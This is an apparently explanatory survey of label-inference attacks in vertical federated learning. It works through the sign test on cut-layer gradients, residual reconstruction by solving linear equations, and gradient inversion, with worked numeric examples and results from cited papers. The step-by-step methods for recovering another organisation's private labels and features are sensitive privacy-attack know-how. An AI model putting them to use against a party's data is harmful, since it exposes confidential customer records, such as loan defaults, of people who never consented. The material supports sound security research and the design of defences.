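# Reconstructing private labels and features from bottom-model gradients in vertical federated learning

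## What does each party see when a model is trained on vertically split data?

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets organisations that hold different information about the same people train one machine-learning model together without pooling their records. If the data were a spreadsheet with a row for each person, each organisation would hold different columns. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of WeBank, a Chinese online bank that builds risk models of its business customers together with an invoice agency. Horizontal federated learning, the older form, which Google proposed in 2016, divides the data by rows. It suits cases such as training a shared model on millions of phones that hold the same kind of data about different users.

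The parties do not share raw records, but they must exchange numbers calculated from those records to train a joint model. Since about 2019, researchers have worked out how one party can use these numbers to recover another's private data. The usual target is the labels, the outcomes that the model learns to predict.

For example, a bank and a retailer may have many customers in common. The bank knows its borrowers' incomes and who defaulted on past loans. The retailer knows what the same people buy. Together they might predict default better than the bank can alone. The bank is the active party because it holds the labels. The retailer holds only features (the input columns), so it is a passive party. This example has one passive party, but a system may have several.

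Before training, the two firms must find their common customers. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the identifiers they share and hides the rest. Both then work from the same list, so the retailer can link every customer-level number it later receives to a particular person. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that nobody in VFL needs to infer whether a person was in the training data, because the customer matching already shows this.

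### One training step

Each party runs its own part of the model, called its bottom model, on its own features. The bank also runs the top model, which combines the bottom models' outputs into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters (the numerical weights) of all these parts in small steps, each using a small batch of customers. The procedure below comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for every type of model it covers.

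For customer i, the retailer feeds the features xᵢ into its bottom model, which has parameters θ, and sends the output uᵢ (a single score or a longer vector) to the bank. The bank computes vᵢ from its own features and passes uᵢ and vᵢ to the top model, which outputs a predicted probability pᵢ. The bank then compares pᵢ with the true label yᵢ using a loss ℓᵢ, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label.

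Then the calculation runs backwards. The bank works out how the loss would change if uᵢ changed slightly. The answer, dᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂uᵢ, is the cut-layer gradient, so called because the cut layer is where the two firms' parts of the model meet. There is one such vector per customer, as long as uᵢ itself. The bank sends it to the retailer, which could not compute it without the labels and the top model. The retailer, for its part, knows how uᵢ depends on θ, and the chain rule of calculus joins the two pieces:

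g = ∂L/∂θ = (1/b) Σᵢ (∂uᵢ/∂θ)ᵀ dᵢ

Here L is the average loss over the b customers in the batch, and g is the bottom-model gradient. The retailer subtracts a small multiple of g from θ, and the next batch begins.

The sum in this formula has a simple origin. The batch loss is an average of single customers' losses, so its derivative is an average of their derivatives, and customer i's loss depends on θ only through uᵢ. Each customer therefore adds one term. The factor ∂uᵢ/∂θ in that term comes wholly from the retailer's own data and parameters, while dᵢ comes from the bank. So g is a weighted sum over customers, and the weights depend on the labels. (Some authors add up the terms without dividing by b. Both parties know b, so an attacker loses nothing either way.)

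The bank has to send each dᵢ separately, not just their average. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, each dᵢ is a derivative with respect to a different customer's output, and the retailer has to multiply it by that customer's ∂uᵢ/∂θ before summing. If the bank averaged or shuffled the vectors, the retailer would compute a wrong gradient. For the same reason, Li and colleagues reject differential privacy as a standard here. It measures how well an aggregate conceals one person's presence in it, whereas the retailer receives a separate vector for each person and already knows whose it is.

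### Three types of model

What an observer can infer from dᵢ and g depends heavily on the form of the bottom and top models. Kang and colleagues distinguish three types, which recur throughout the literature.

| Type | Bank's bottom model | Retailer's bottom model | How the outputs combine | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical logistic regression | one linear layer | one linear layer | addition | sigmoid, with nothing to train |
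| Neural networks with features on both sides | neural network | neural network | end to end, as one longer vector | trained neural network |
| Split network, bank has only labels | none | neural network | nothing to combine | trained neural network |

Kang and colleagues describe logistic regression as widely used in finance and the two network types as popular in recommendation systems.

In vertical logistic regression, uᵢ is a single number, the weighted sum θ·xᵢ of the retailer's features. The bank adds its own score to get zᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ, then applies the sigmoid function to get the predicted probability of default, pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). With cross-entropy loss, the derivative is dᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ, the difference between prediction and label, which is called the residual. The label is 0 for a customer who repaid and 1 for one who defaulted, and pᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the residual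 is positive for everyone who repaid and negative for everyone who defaulted.

The other factor, ∂uᵢ/∂θ, is just xᵢ, so the retailer's gradient is g = (1/b) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. Suppose a batch holds two customers with two retailer features each. The first customer has features (1, 2). The model predicts default with probability 0.7, but she repaid, so her residual is 0.7. The second has features (3, 1) and a predicted probability of 0.6, and he defaulted, so his residual is −0.4. The retailer's gradient is the average of 0.7 × (1, 2) and −0.4 × (3, 1), which is (−0.25, 0.5). In an unprotected system, the retailer receives 0.7 and −0.4 before it computes that average, and their signs reveal both labels.

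The early paper *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019) contains the same observation about signs, but it defines the residual as label minus prediction, so a defaulter's residual is positive rather than negative. Its protocol sends the residuals only in encrypted form.

With neural networks on both sides, uᵢ becomes a vector of learned features, and the bank's top model has trainable weights of its own that mix uᵢ with vᵢ. The retailer sees none of this. In a split network the bank brings no features, only its list of defaults, and the retailer's network does all the work on the inputs. Li and colleagues study this case with an advertising example: a media platform knows what its users watch, and an advertiser knows who went on to buy. For two classes they write the cut-layer gradient as

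dᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇h(uᵢ)

where h is the top model. The residual is still in there, but it multiplies a vector that only the bank can compute, so the retailer can no longer look up a sign. (It can still compare the lengths and directions of these vectors across customers, which often separates two classes.)

If a bank holds only labels, those labels are far more exposed when the model is logistic regression, because the sigmoid has no parameters and the retailer therefore holds the entire model. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) proves that in this case the retailer can determine the labels of any batch with probability one. It also mentions a cruder method, in which the retailer runs the trained model on its own data and uses the predictions as guesses.

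Whether the top model is trainable matters as much as who holds features. Even with two neural bottom models, the top model can be a fixed function, as when the bank only adds up their outputs and converts the totals into probabilities. Papers name these cases inconsistently. The survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues uses "splitVFL" when the top model is trainable and "aggVFL" when it is fixed. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues) makes the same distinction but calls the two cases VFL with and without model splitting. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey's terms differently, with "aggVFL" meaning that the active party has only labels and "splitVFL" meaning that it also has features.

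Using a trained top model also changes which party holds the link between features and labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) on five image datasets with five network designs. The most informative layer of the top model had between 13 and 307 times as much information about the labels as the most informative layer of the bottom models, and the gap widened as they added passive parties. According to them, the bottom models mostly extract features, and the top model maps those features to labels.

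### Reading one customer's label

Now let the bank sort past loans into three classes: repaid on time, repaid late, defaulted. Each bottom model gives every customer three scores, one per class. The bank adds its scores to the retailer's, s = u + v, and applies softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid, which turns the totals into probabilities that sum to one:

pⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

If c is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p꜀, which equals −s꜀ + log Σₖ e^(sₖ). Differentiating with respect to sⱼ gives pⱼ for each wrong class and p꜀ − 1 for the true one. The total s is the retailer's u plus a term that does not depend on u, so the gradient with respect to u is the same as the gradient with respect to s.

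Suppose the model gives a customer the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the customer repaid late, which is the second class. The bank sends back (0.2, 0.5 − 1, 0.3) = (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is always negative and the others are always positive. The retailer can therefore identify the label from the position of the negative entry, without knowing the bank's features, scores or parameters. It can also recover the joint model's prediction, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), by adding 1 to that entry.

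Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, prove a lemma that under a fixed softmax and cross-entropy, anyone who knows the cut-layer gradient knows the label. This attack is called direct label inference. Fu and colleagues, who presented their version at USENIX Security 2022, trace the idea to earlier work by Zhao and others on horizontal federated learning. The formulas in Fu and colleagues' and Kang and colleagues' versions apply the softmax to the attacker's own scores alone, but it should run over the sum of all parties' scores, as in the lemma. The signs are the same either way, so the mistake does not affect the attack.

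Fu and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets: three of everyday images with up to 100 classes, one of text questions, one of advertisement clicks and one of breast-tissue scans. They recovered every training label in all six, as the algebra predicts. The attack also works when the loss weights some classes more heavily than others, because a positive weight doesn't change the gradient's sign. In *LEA*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) still list its accuracy as up to 100% wherever the active party uses a fixed softmax.

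The retailer receives gradients only during training, so the sign test reveals nothing about customers who first appear when the finished model is in use. The test also needs a fixed top model to be fully accurate. *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed and trainable top models on a dataset of electric-motor signals with 11 classes. The sign test reached 100% accuracy with a fixed top model and 56% with a trainable one, and its accuracy kept falling as the top model gained layers. Guessing among 11 equally common classes would score about 9%, so 56% is still a substantial leak.

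How much this attack matters in practice is disputed. Zhu and colleagues consider a fixed top model rare because the top model is usually trained. That may hold for neural networks, but logistic regression always has a fixed top model. If logistic regression is as common in finance as Kang and colleagues report, a bank predicting loan defaults is the kind of user the attack would affect.

If the sigmoid or softmax is fixed, a bank that sends dᵢ unencrypted reveals its labels. Some systems therefore encrypt all the per-customer values and let each party see only its own batch gradient g, on the common assumption that an average over many customers is safe to share.

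### Who might attack, and from where

Most studies assume a semi-honest adversary, often called "honest-but-curious", which follows the protocol exactly but analyses everything it receives. This is a mild assumption, and such an attacker is hard to catch because every message it sends is correct. Yu and colleagues contrast it with malicious participants, who send false values or alter their own training, and note that several attackers may also collude.

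The usual adversary is the passive party, here the retailer. It knows its own features, its parameters θ at every step, the gradient g and which customers are in each batch. Kang and colleagues assume it also knows the number of classes, the structure of the model and the shape of the other party's input. It mainly wants the labels, which Fu and colleagues suggest a dishonest participant could sell or use to build a rival business.

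The retailer might also try to reconstruct the bank's features, such as borrowers' incomes. Kang and colleagues set this aside as impractical because the retailer receives only the cut-layer gradient from the bank during training. Zhu and colleagues later reported reconstructing another party's features from the same position, but their attacker started with a small set of complete records, with both parties' features and the labels, and used them to train a reconstruction model. A retailer without such records is much closer to the case that Kang and colleagues had in mind.

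*CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead places the adversary at a server that coordinates the training. The server picks the samples for each batch, broadcasts the model's parameters to the data holders and collects their gradients. It then uses the parameters and gradients to reconstruct the data holders' raw inputs. No one is in this position in the procedure that the bank and the retailer follow, because neither θ nor g ever leaves the retailer. CAFE's results apply to protocols in which the data holders upload their gradients in readable form, and extending them to other protocols requires a separate argument.

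The bank can also attack the retailer to get its purchase data. Without encryption, the bank sees the output uᵢ for every customer, along with its own bottom model and the top model. It does not see g, so its attacks mostly start from the outputs. In logistic regression, each uᵢ is a product of the retailer's weights and features, and the bank knows neither.

When encryption leaves the retailer with only g, it has to work from a quantity that blends the dᵢ of the whole batch, a difficulty the sign test avoids. The labels affect g only through the dᵢ, so several attacks work in stages. Residual reconstruction, as Kang and colleagues describe it, first solves for the residuals and then applies a scoring rule that turns each one into a guess at the label. In CAFE, the server first recovers, for every sample, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of the network's first fully connected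 layer, then that layer's inputs, and finally the original data. Gradient inversion instead searches directly for labels and bank scores that would together reproduce the observed g.

Liu, Zou and colleagues write the batch gradient at the last layer of a neural bottom model as a product of two matrices. The attacker, here the retailer, computes one of them itself, and the other holds the unknown cut-layer gradients. In logistic regression, the known matrix is the retailer's own table of purchases.

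## How does residual reconstruction recover labels in logistic regression?

In the encrypted systems that researchers have attacked with residual reconstruction, the retailer still sees its batch gradient g unencrypted at the end of each training step. It also knows every feature used to compute g. For logistic regression, this is often enough to work out each customer's residual, and from that the label.

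### The equations behind a batch gradient

The retailer's gradient is g = (1/b) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ is customer i's residual, pᵢ − yᵢ. Multiplying g by the batch size b gives the plain sum, G. Now put the batch into a table X with one row per customer and one column per feature. The formula becomes

Xᵀr = G

where r lists the b residuals and Xᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. This is shorthand for d ordinary equations, one for each of the retailer's d features. The equation for feature j is

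Σᵢ xᵢⱼ rᵢ = Gⱼ

The retailer owns X and has received G, so only the residuals are unknown. Some systems penalise large weights, which adds a term αθ to the gradient. The retailer knows its own weights θ, so it can subtract that term first.

The d equations in b unknowns have exactly one solution when the b rows of X are linearly independent, meaning that no customer's features are a weighted sum of the other customers' features. This is equivalent to X having rank b. A matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns, so the batch can be no larger than the number of independent features the retailer holds.

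Hu, Tang and colleagues proved in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* that when the features come from a continuous probability distribution, b ≤ d is enough for the equations to have at most one solution with probability one. In three dimensions, for example, a randomly drawn vector has probability zero of lying exactly in the plane spanned by two others. Purchase records contain counts, categories and yes/no flags, so this result does not cover them. If two customers bought the same things, their rows are identical, and the retailer can recover only the sum of their residuals.

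Once the retailer has the residuals, it reads the labels from their signs. A residual is positive if the customer repaid (label 0) and negative if the customer defaulted (label 1).

Jiang and colleagues estimate that residual reconstruction takes O(d³) operations, where d is the number of features. For a thousand features, that is about a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Their 2026 comparison of nine label attacks lists only residual reconstruction and their own attack as working on logistic regression. Residual reconstruction needs no labelled examples and works on batch gradients, but it requires a fixed top model.

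### A worked example

Take a batch of two customers with three retailer features each, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Their true residuals are 0.3 and −0.4. The retailer sees only the summed gradient, which is 0.3 × (1, 0, 2) − 0.4 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.3, −0.4, 0.2). It writes down three equations:

- r₁ = 0.3
- r₂ = −0.4
- 2r₁ + r₂ = 0.2

The first two equations give the residuals, and so the labels 0 and 1. The residuals also satisfy the third equation, which is spare: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker can use spare equations as a check, because if the retailer had the wrong list of customers for this batch, its equations would normally contradict one another.

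Now add a third customer with features (1, 1, 3) and residual 0.2. The summed gradient becomes (0.5, −0.2, 0.8), and the equations are r₁ + r₃ = 0.5, r₂ + r₃ = −0.2 and 2r₁ + r₂ + 3r₃ = 0.8. There are three equations for three unknowns, but the last one is just twice the first plus the second, so it adds nothing. The cause is visible in the features: (1, 1, 3) is the sum of (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The table has rank 2, and every set of residuals of the form (0.3 + t, −0.4 + t, 0.2 − t) fits the gradient perfectly. Different values of t give different labels:

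| t | Residuals | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.1, −0.8, 0.6 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6, −0.1, −0.1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, −0.3 | 0, 0, 1 |

Residuals must lie between −1 and 1, so t must lie between −0.6 and 0.7, and only these four of the eight possible labellings for three customers fit that range. When the rank condition fails, the retailer therefore can't be certain of the labels, but the gradient still gives it partial information about the batch.

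The retailer can still get an answer by using least squares, which Kang and colleagues describe as finding the residuals r that minimize the squared error ‖Xᵀr − G‖². If the equations have one solution, least squares finds it. If they have many, all of them have zero error, and standard routines return the shortest residual vector. Here that means t = 0.1 and residuals of (0.4, −0.3, 0.1), whose signs happen to give the correct labels.

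This method can get labels wrong. Suppose the same three customers had residuals of 0.1, −0.6 and 0.2, so that the true labels are again 0, 1, 0. The summed gradient is then (0.3, −0.4, 0.2), and the shortest solution is roughly (0.33, −0.37, −0.03). The retailer would wrongly label the third customer a defaulter. For this reason, Kang and colleagues treat the estimated residuals as scores and measure how well ranking customers by them separates defaulters from the rest.

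The retailer cannot directly pool equations from several steps, because the residuals change with the weights at every step, so each new batch adds b unknowns along with its d equations. Passive parties that collude can pool their equations from the same step, because their gradients depend on the same residuals. For example, two parties with 20 features each can combine 40 equations for one batch.

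### From a remark in 2019 to an attack in 2022

*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012), which predates federated learning, uses equations of this kind to attack slightly noisy releases of fitted regression models. The gradient of a fitted logistic regression is zero, so the transposed feature matrix times the residuals must equal zero. An attacker who knows the features and the weights can compute the predictions, leaving only the secret labels unknown. The attacker combines the equations from several models, each fitted to a different block of features, and solves them by least squares or by minimising the sum of absolute errors.

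In VFL, the idea first appeared as a remark in a security analysis. *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator*, by Yang, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu, describes a protocol in which the bank encrypts the residuals so that only it can decrypt them. The retailer computes its gradient on the encrypted values using homomorphic encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added without decrypting them. It then adds a random mask, which hides the gradient from the bank, and sends the result to the bank. The bank decrypts it and sends it back, and the retailer removes the mask to get its gradient without ever seeing a decrypted residual.

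But the retailer does end up with its gradient. Yang and colleagues observed that a gradient over m features gives m linear combinations of the n residuals, so the retailer can solve for the residuals and read off the labels whenever m ≥ n. They noted that the retailer would also learn the joint predictions and, from those, the bank's own score for each customer. They still concluded that the protocol was secure in practice, given "careful boundary condition checking".

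That check is harder to pass than it sounds. One of their two test datasets, Citeseer, has 105,354 columns. A party holding a tenth of them would have over 10,000 features, far more than the number of rows in a typical batch. (The dataset is also nearly empty, with fewer than three non-zero entries per row on average, so some rows in a batch may coincide and spoil the rank condition.)

Li, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*, set up the same equations with the roles reversed. Their attacker holds the labels and solves for the other party's encrypted scores to help recover that party's features. They considered having too few features the only serious obstacle, since real records are rarely dependent on one another. They suggested that an attacker with too few features could add columns of random numbers. Each column contributes an equation,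 and in their account the model learns to ignore these columns as it converges because they predict nothing. A retailer trying to recover labels could do the same, though inventing data stretches the idea of a semi-honest party.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the label attack in *Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression*, where they applied the equations to the Baidu protocol. Like the Baidu paper, they use the opposite sign for the residual. They argue that the condition usually holds, because many companies have thousands of features and prefer small batches for faster convergence. They infer full rank directly from having more features than customers, which is safe for continuous measurements but less safe for categories.

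Their four public datasets and settings were as follows.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Samples | Retailer's features | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | whether a person has breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 16 |
| sklearn-digits | whether a handwritten digit is odd | 1,797 | 64 | 32 |
| census-income | whether a person earns $50,000 a year | 48,842 | 81 | 32 |
| give-me-some-credit | whether a lender will grant a loan | 150,000 | 10 | 8 |

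Tan and colleagues state that the labels leak in all four cases because there are more features than samples in the batch. This is probably right for these settings, but they deduce it from those two counts and report no success rate for the attack. Their measurements are of three ways to mask the residuals.

The settings also favour the attacker because Tan and colleagues gave the passive party every feature and left the active party with only the labels. The passive party therefore holds the entire model, and Hu and colleagues proved that no batch's labels are safe in that case. Their proof covers even batches too large to satisfy the rank condition, provided the features come from a continuous distribution.

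In the three-customer example, the model's predictions were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, which a retailer with all the features can calculate. The retailer multiplies each customer's features by their prediction and adds the results to get (0.5, 0.8, 1.8). Subtracting the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.8) leaves (0, 1, 1), the sum of the defaulters' features. Only the second customer's features match, so the second customer is the sole defaulter. The plain equations did not determine the labels in this batch, but the retailer can recover them because a label can take only two values.

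If the remainder had been (1, 1, 3), the retailer could not have told whether the third customer had defaulted or the first two had. Such coincidences can occur when features are whole numbers, but the continuity assumption rules them out. Even when the answer is unique, finding it can be slow. If a batch of 50 customers fails the rank condition, checking every combination of defaulters means trying about 10¹⁵ combinations.

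Kang and colleagues tested the attack using least squares, with the features divided between the two parties. It reached an AUC of 66.0 on records of credit-card clients, where the passive party held 13 of the 23 features, and 76.4 on sensor recordings of passing vehicles, where the passive party held 50 of 100. Guessing gives an AUC of 50. When the passive party could read the residuals directly, the sign test scored 100 on both datasets. If the equations had had a unique solution, least squares would have recovered the same residuals and also scored 100, so the batches were probably too large for the rank condition, though the paper does not give their size.

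They also tried a simpler method, which guesses labels by applying a sigmoid to the output of the passive party's own trained bottom model. It scored 21.8 points above its baseline on the credit data and 41.7 on the vehicle data, compared with 16.0 and 26.4 for residual reconstruction. The comparison is loose because the simpler method predicts labels for new customers after training, while residual reconstruction recovers those of the training customers. Still, when the equations are underdetermined, solving them approximately may reveal less than the trained model does.

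### When the system replaces the sigmoid with a straight line

So far the sign of a residual has always given the right label. This depends on the exact sigmoid, which the Baidu protocol can use because the retailer sends its scores unencrypted and the bank does the calculation in the clear. Other protocols encrypt the scores too. The usual form of homomorphic encryption can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, and the sigmoid needs an exponential. Many systems therefore use a straight line that touches the sigmoid at zero:

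1/(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 1/2 + z/4

where z is the customer's total score from both parties. The residual becomes 1/2 + z/4 − y. The gradient is still a weighted sum of the retailer's features, so the equations and the rank condition stay exactly as they were, and the retailer can still solve for these approximate residuals. Hu and colleagues write them as f = z − 2y, with labels of +1 and −1, which is the same quantity multiplied by four.

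The sign of the residual is now a less reliable guide to the label. For a defaulter, the approximate residual is z/4 − 1/2, which is negative only if z is below 2. For a customer who repaid, it is z/4 + 1/2, which is positive only if z is above −2. For a defaulter with a score of 3, the exact sigmoid gives a probability of 0.95 and a residual of −0.05, but the linear approximation gives a "probability" of 1.25 and a residual of +0.25, so the retailer would wrongly conclude that the customer repaid.

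The sign test's errors occur on customers whom the model classifies correctly and with confidence. At z = 2, the exact sigmoid already gives an 88% chance of default. Hu and colleagues show that training with the straight line is equivalent to ordinary linear regression with target scores of +2 for one class and −2 for the other. A good fit leaves scores scattered on both sides of these targets, and each score that overshoots has a residual with the wrong sign, so the sign test becomes less accurate as the model improves.

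The retailer can work around this by attacking early, when scores are still small. Every customer appears in one batch during the first pass through the data, and the retailer needs only one reliable sign per customer, so later failures of the test don't matter.

### How long the signs stay reliable

Hu and colleagues worked out how many steps the retailer can rely on by tracking the largest score in the dataset. They assume that each customer's features across both parties form a vector of length at most 1, as they would after suitable rescaling.

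Let h be the largest absolute score plus 2. No approximate residual, in the f form, can exceed h in size. One training step with learning rate η changes customer j's score by η/4 times the batch average of fᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ), where the vectors now include both parties' features. Since the vectors have length at most 1, the product xᵢ·xⱼ is at most 1 in size, and the score moves by at most ηh/4. So after each step

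new h ≤ (1 + η/4) × old h

If all weights start at zero, every score is zero and h starts at 2. The sign test is safe while all scores stay below 2 in size, which means while h is below 4. So h must double before the test can fail, and this takes at least

T = log 2 / log(1 + η/4)

steps. With η = 0.1 the result is about 28 steps. A dataset of 1,000 customers in batches of 50 takes 20 steps to go through once, so the retailer has collected every label before the guarantee runs out, as long as it holds at least 50 independent features to solve each batch.

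For small learning rates, T is close to 2.8/η, so a lower learning rate extends the guarantee. With 100,000 customers and the same batch size and learning rate, one pass takes 2,000 steps, and the guarantee covers only about the first 1,400 customers. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every customer in a batch shifts the scores in the same direction. In practice, many of these shifts cancel.

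Nonzero starting weights use up part of the margin. If the largest initial score is ε rather than zero, the number of safe steps falls to log(4/(2 + ε)) / log(1 + η/4). With ε = 1 and η = 0.1, that is about 12 steps, enough for some 600 of the 1,000 customers. The retailer needs only the rule that generated the starting weights, not their exact values.

Two common rules, Xavier and Kaiming initialisation, draw small random weights that shrink as the number of features grows. Hu and colleagues proved that under these rules all initial scores are small with probability at least 1 − 2n·e^(−√d), where n is the number of samples and d now counts both parties' features. The guarantee is stronger when d is larger. For 12,665 images of 784 pixels each, the chance of failure is below two in a hundred million. For 27,000 clients with 23 features, the formula gives a negative lower bound, so it guarantees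 nothing.

Large random weights, such as draws from a standard normal distribution, can make the sign test fail from the first step, because the scores outweigh the labels. They also slow training. Hu and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for privacy.

Hu and colleagues also analysed substitutes for the sigmoid other than a straight line. One is a cubic curve, which follows the sigmoid more closely. Another is a three-piece function that is flat at 0, rises in a straight line, and is flat again at 1.

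| How the system computes the sigmoid | When the sign gives the true label | Guaranteed steps from zero weights, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly | always | no limit |
| straight line | while all scores are below 2 in size | about 28 |
| cubic curve | while all scores are below about 3.2 in size | about 38 |
| three pieces | whenever the residual is not exactly zero | no limit, but some customers give no sign |

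In the three-piece version, a residual is exactly zero when the model predicts a customer's label correctly and the score's absolute value is at least 0.5. The retailer then learns nothing about that customer's label from that step, but it never infers a wrong label. If the weights start at zero, every customer in the first batch has a score of zero, so the sign of each residual reveals the label.

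### What the experiments tested

Hu and colleagues tried the sign test on two datasets. One has 12,665 training images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The other covers 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, with 23 features each and whether the client defaulted as the label. They used the straight-line sigmoid, batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, gave each party half of the features, and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

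On the digits, with Xavier initialisation, the test recovered 100% of the labels for several passes through the data. With zero initial weights, it did so for ten more passes. Kaiming initialisation gave results similar to Xavier's. For images scaled to length 1, the bound guarantees correct signs for about 278 steps at this learning rate, or between five and six passes. The signs stayed correct for much longer than that.

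On the credit data, Xavier initialisation kept the attack's success rate below 100%. With only 23 features, the random starting weights are comparatively large, which is consistent with the lack of a useful guarantee noted above. The model also learned more slowly than it did from zero weights. Hu and colleagues think this slower learning partly explains why most vertical logistic regression frameworks start from zero, which is also the best starting point for the attacker.

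These figures measure only whether the signs of the residuals match the labels, which Hu and colleagues pointed out does not depend on the batch size or on how the parties divide the features. Solving the equations for the residuals does depend on both. On the credit data the retailer would hold 11 or 12 features against a batch of 256, which leaves more than 200 unknowns undetermined. On the digits it would hold 392 pixels, some of them blank in every image, so a unique solution is possible but not certain. For batches larger than the number of features, Hu and colleagues devised an active attack, in which the retailer inserts extra random features into the encrypted calculation to obtain more equations.

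## How does gradient inversion recover labels from a neural network?

In logistic regression the retailer solves equations, but for neural networks researchers borrowed a search method from ordinary (horizontal) federated learning. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han started with random noise in place of a user's private images, calculated the gradient the noise would produce, and adjusted the noise until its gradient matched the one the user sent to the server. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method recovered images pixel by pixel in batches of up to eight, though only for small images and simple networks.

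Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted the search to labels in VFL in 2021, and a journal version followed in 2022. Their attacker, the retailer, already holds its own inputs, so for each customer it has to find only the label and the bank's scores. With ten classes, that means searching for 20 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

The retailer also knows the exact mean and variance of each batch inside its bottom model, because it calculates them whenever it runs the model. Attackers in horizontal learning may lack these values, since clients have no need to share them. Huang and colleagues showed that a leading image attack relied on them and became much weaker without them.

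### The search, step by step

The attack targets systems that encrypt every per-customer value, so the retailer can read only g. The retailer obtains g through the same masking routine as in the Baidu protocol, except that a trusted third party, rather than the bank, decrypts it. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement black-boxed VFL and say it matches real projects such as FATE, an open-source federated learning platform.

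The top model is a fixed softmax over the summed scores uᵢ + vᵢ. The retailer attacks one batch at a time:

1. It runs its bottom model on the batch to get uᵢ for every customer.
2. For every customer it makes up bank scores v′ᵢ and a label vector y′ᵢ, with one number per class in each. It draws all these numbers at random from a standard normal distribution.
3. It computes the gradient that its bottom model would have received if these guesses were true.
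4. It measures how far this simulated gradient g′ is from the real one.
5. It changes every v′ᵢ and y′ᵢ slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap, and goes back to step 3.

When the search ends, the retailer reads one class per customer from the label vectors. In symbols, the simulated gradient is

g′ = (1/b) Σᵢ ∂ℓ(softmax(uᵢ + v′ᵢ), y′ᵢ)/∂θ

and the retailer looks for the guesses that minimise

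D = ‖g′ − g‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all the bottom model's parameters.

Step 5 depends on how D responds to each guess. Let p′ᵢ be the softmax of uᵢ + v′ᵢ. With cross-entropy loss, and a label vector whose entries sum to 1, the simulated cut-layer gradient is d′ᵢ = p′ᵢ − y′ᵢ. The retailer can also compute Jᵢ = ∂uᵢ/∂θ, the table of derivatives of customer i's scores with respect to the parameters. The chain rule then gives g′ = (1/b) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀd′ᵢ, and the derivative of D with respect to d′ᵢ is

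(2/b) Jᵢ(g′ − g)

The product Jᵢ(g′ − g) is roughly how much customer i's scores would change if the retailer moved its parameters by the current gap. The search makes a large correction to that customer's guess if the change would be large, and almost none if it would be small, because the guess then has little to do with the gap.

The retailer never needs the bank's features or parameters, only scores v′ᵢ that make the softmax come out right.

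### Why a small batch reveals every label

Liu and colleagues proved that, for small batches, the gradient of the bottom model's last layer can be enough for the retailer to determine every label without searching.

Suppose this last layer is fully connected. For each customer it takes in M numbers, called the embedding, aᵢ, and multiplies them by a table of weights W to produce C scores, one per class. The weight in row c and column m multiplies the m-th number of the embedding and affects only the score for class c. If that weight rises by a small amount, customer i's score for class c rises by that amount times aᵢₘ. The weight's gradient, summed over the batch, is therefore

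Q꜀ₘ = Σᵢ dᵢ꜀ aᵢₘ

where dᵢ꜀ is the entry for class c in customer i's cut-layer gradient. Collecting these sums for all weights gives a matrix equation:

Q = UA

Q has C rows and M columns, and the retailer reads it from g. Each row of A contains one customer's embedding, which the retailer computed itself. Each column of U contains one customer's cut-layer gradient, and U is the only unknown.

Each row of the equation can be solved separately. For class c there are M equations in b unknowns, one unknown per customer. They have the same form as the equations for logistic regression, with the embedding in place of the raw features, so there is exactly one solution if A has rank b. Solving all C sets gives all of U, and the one negative entry in each column of U marks that customer's true class.

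So the retailer recovers 100% of the labels whenever the batch is no larger than the rank of A. The rank can't exceed M, the width of the embedding, so this requires a batch of at most M customers. A batch that small isn't always enough, because A loses rank if some of the layer's inputs are zero for the whole batch or if two customers have the same embedding.

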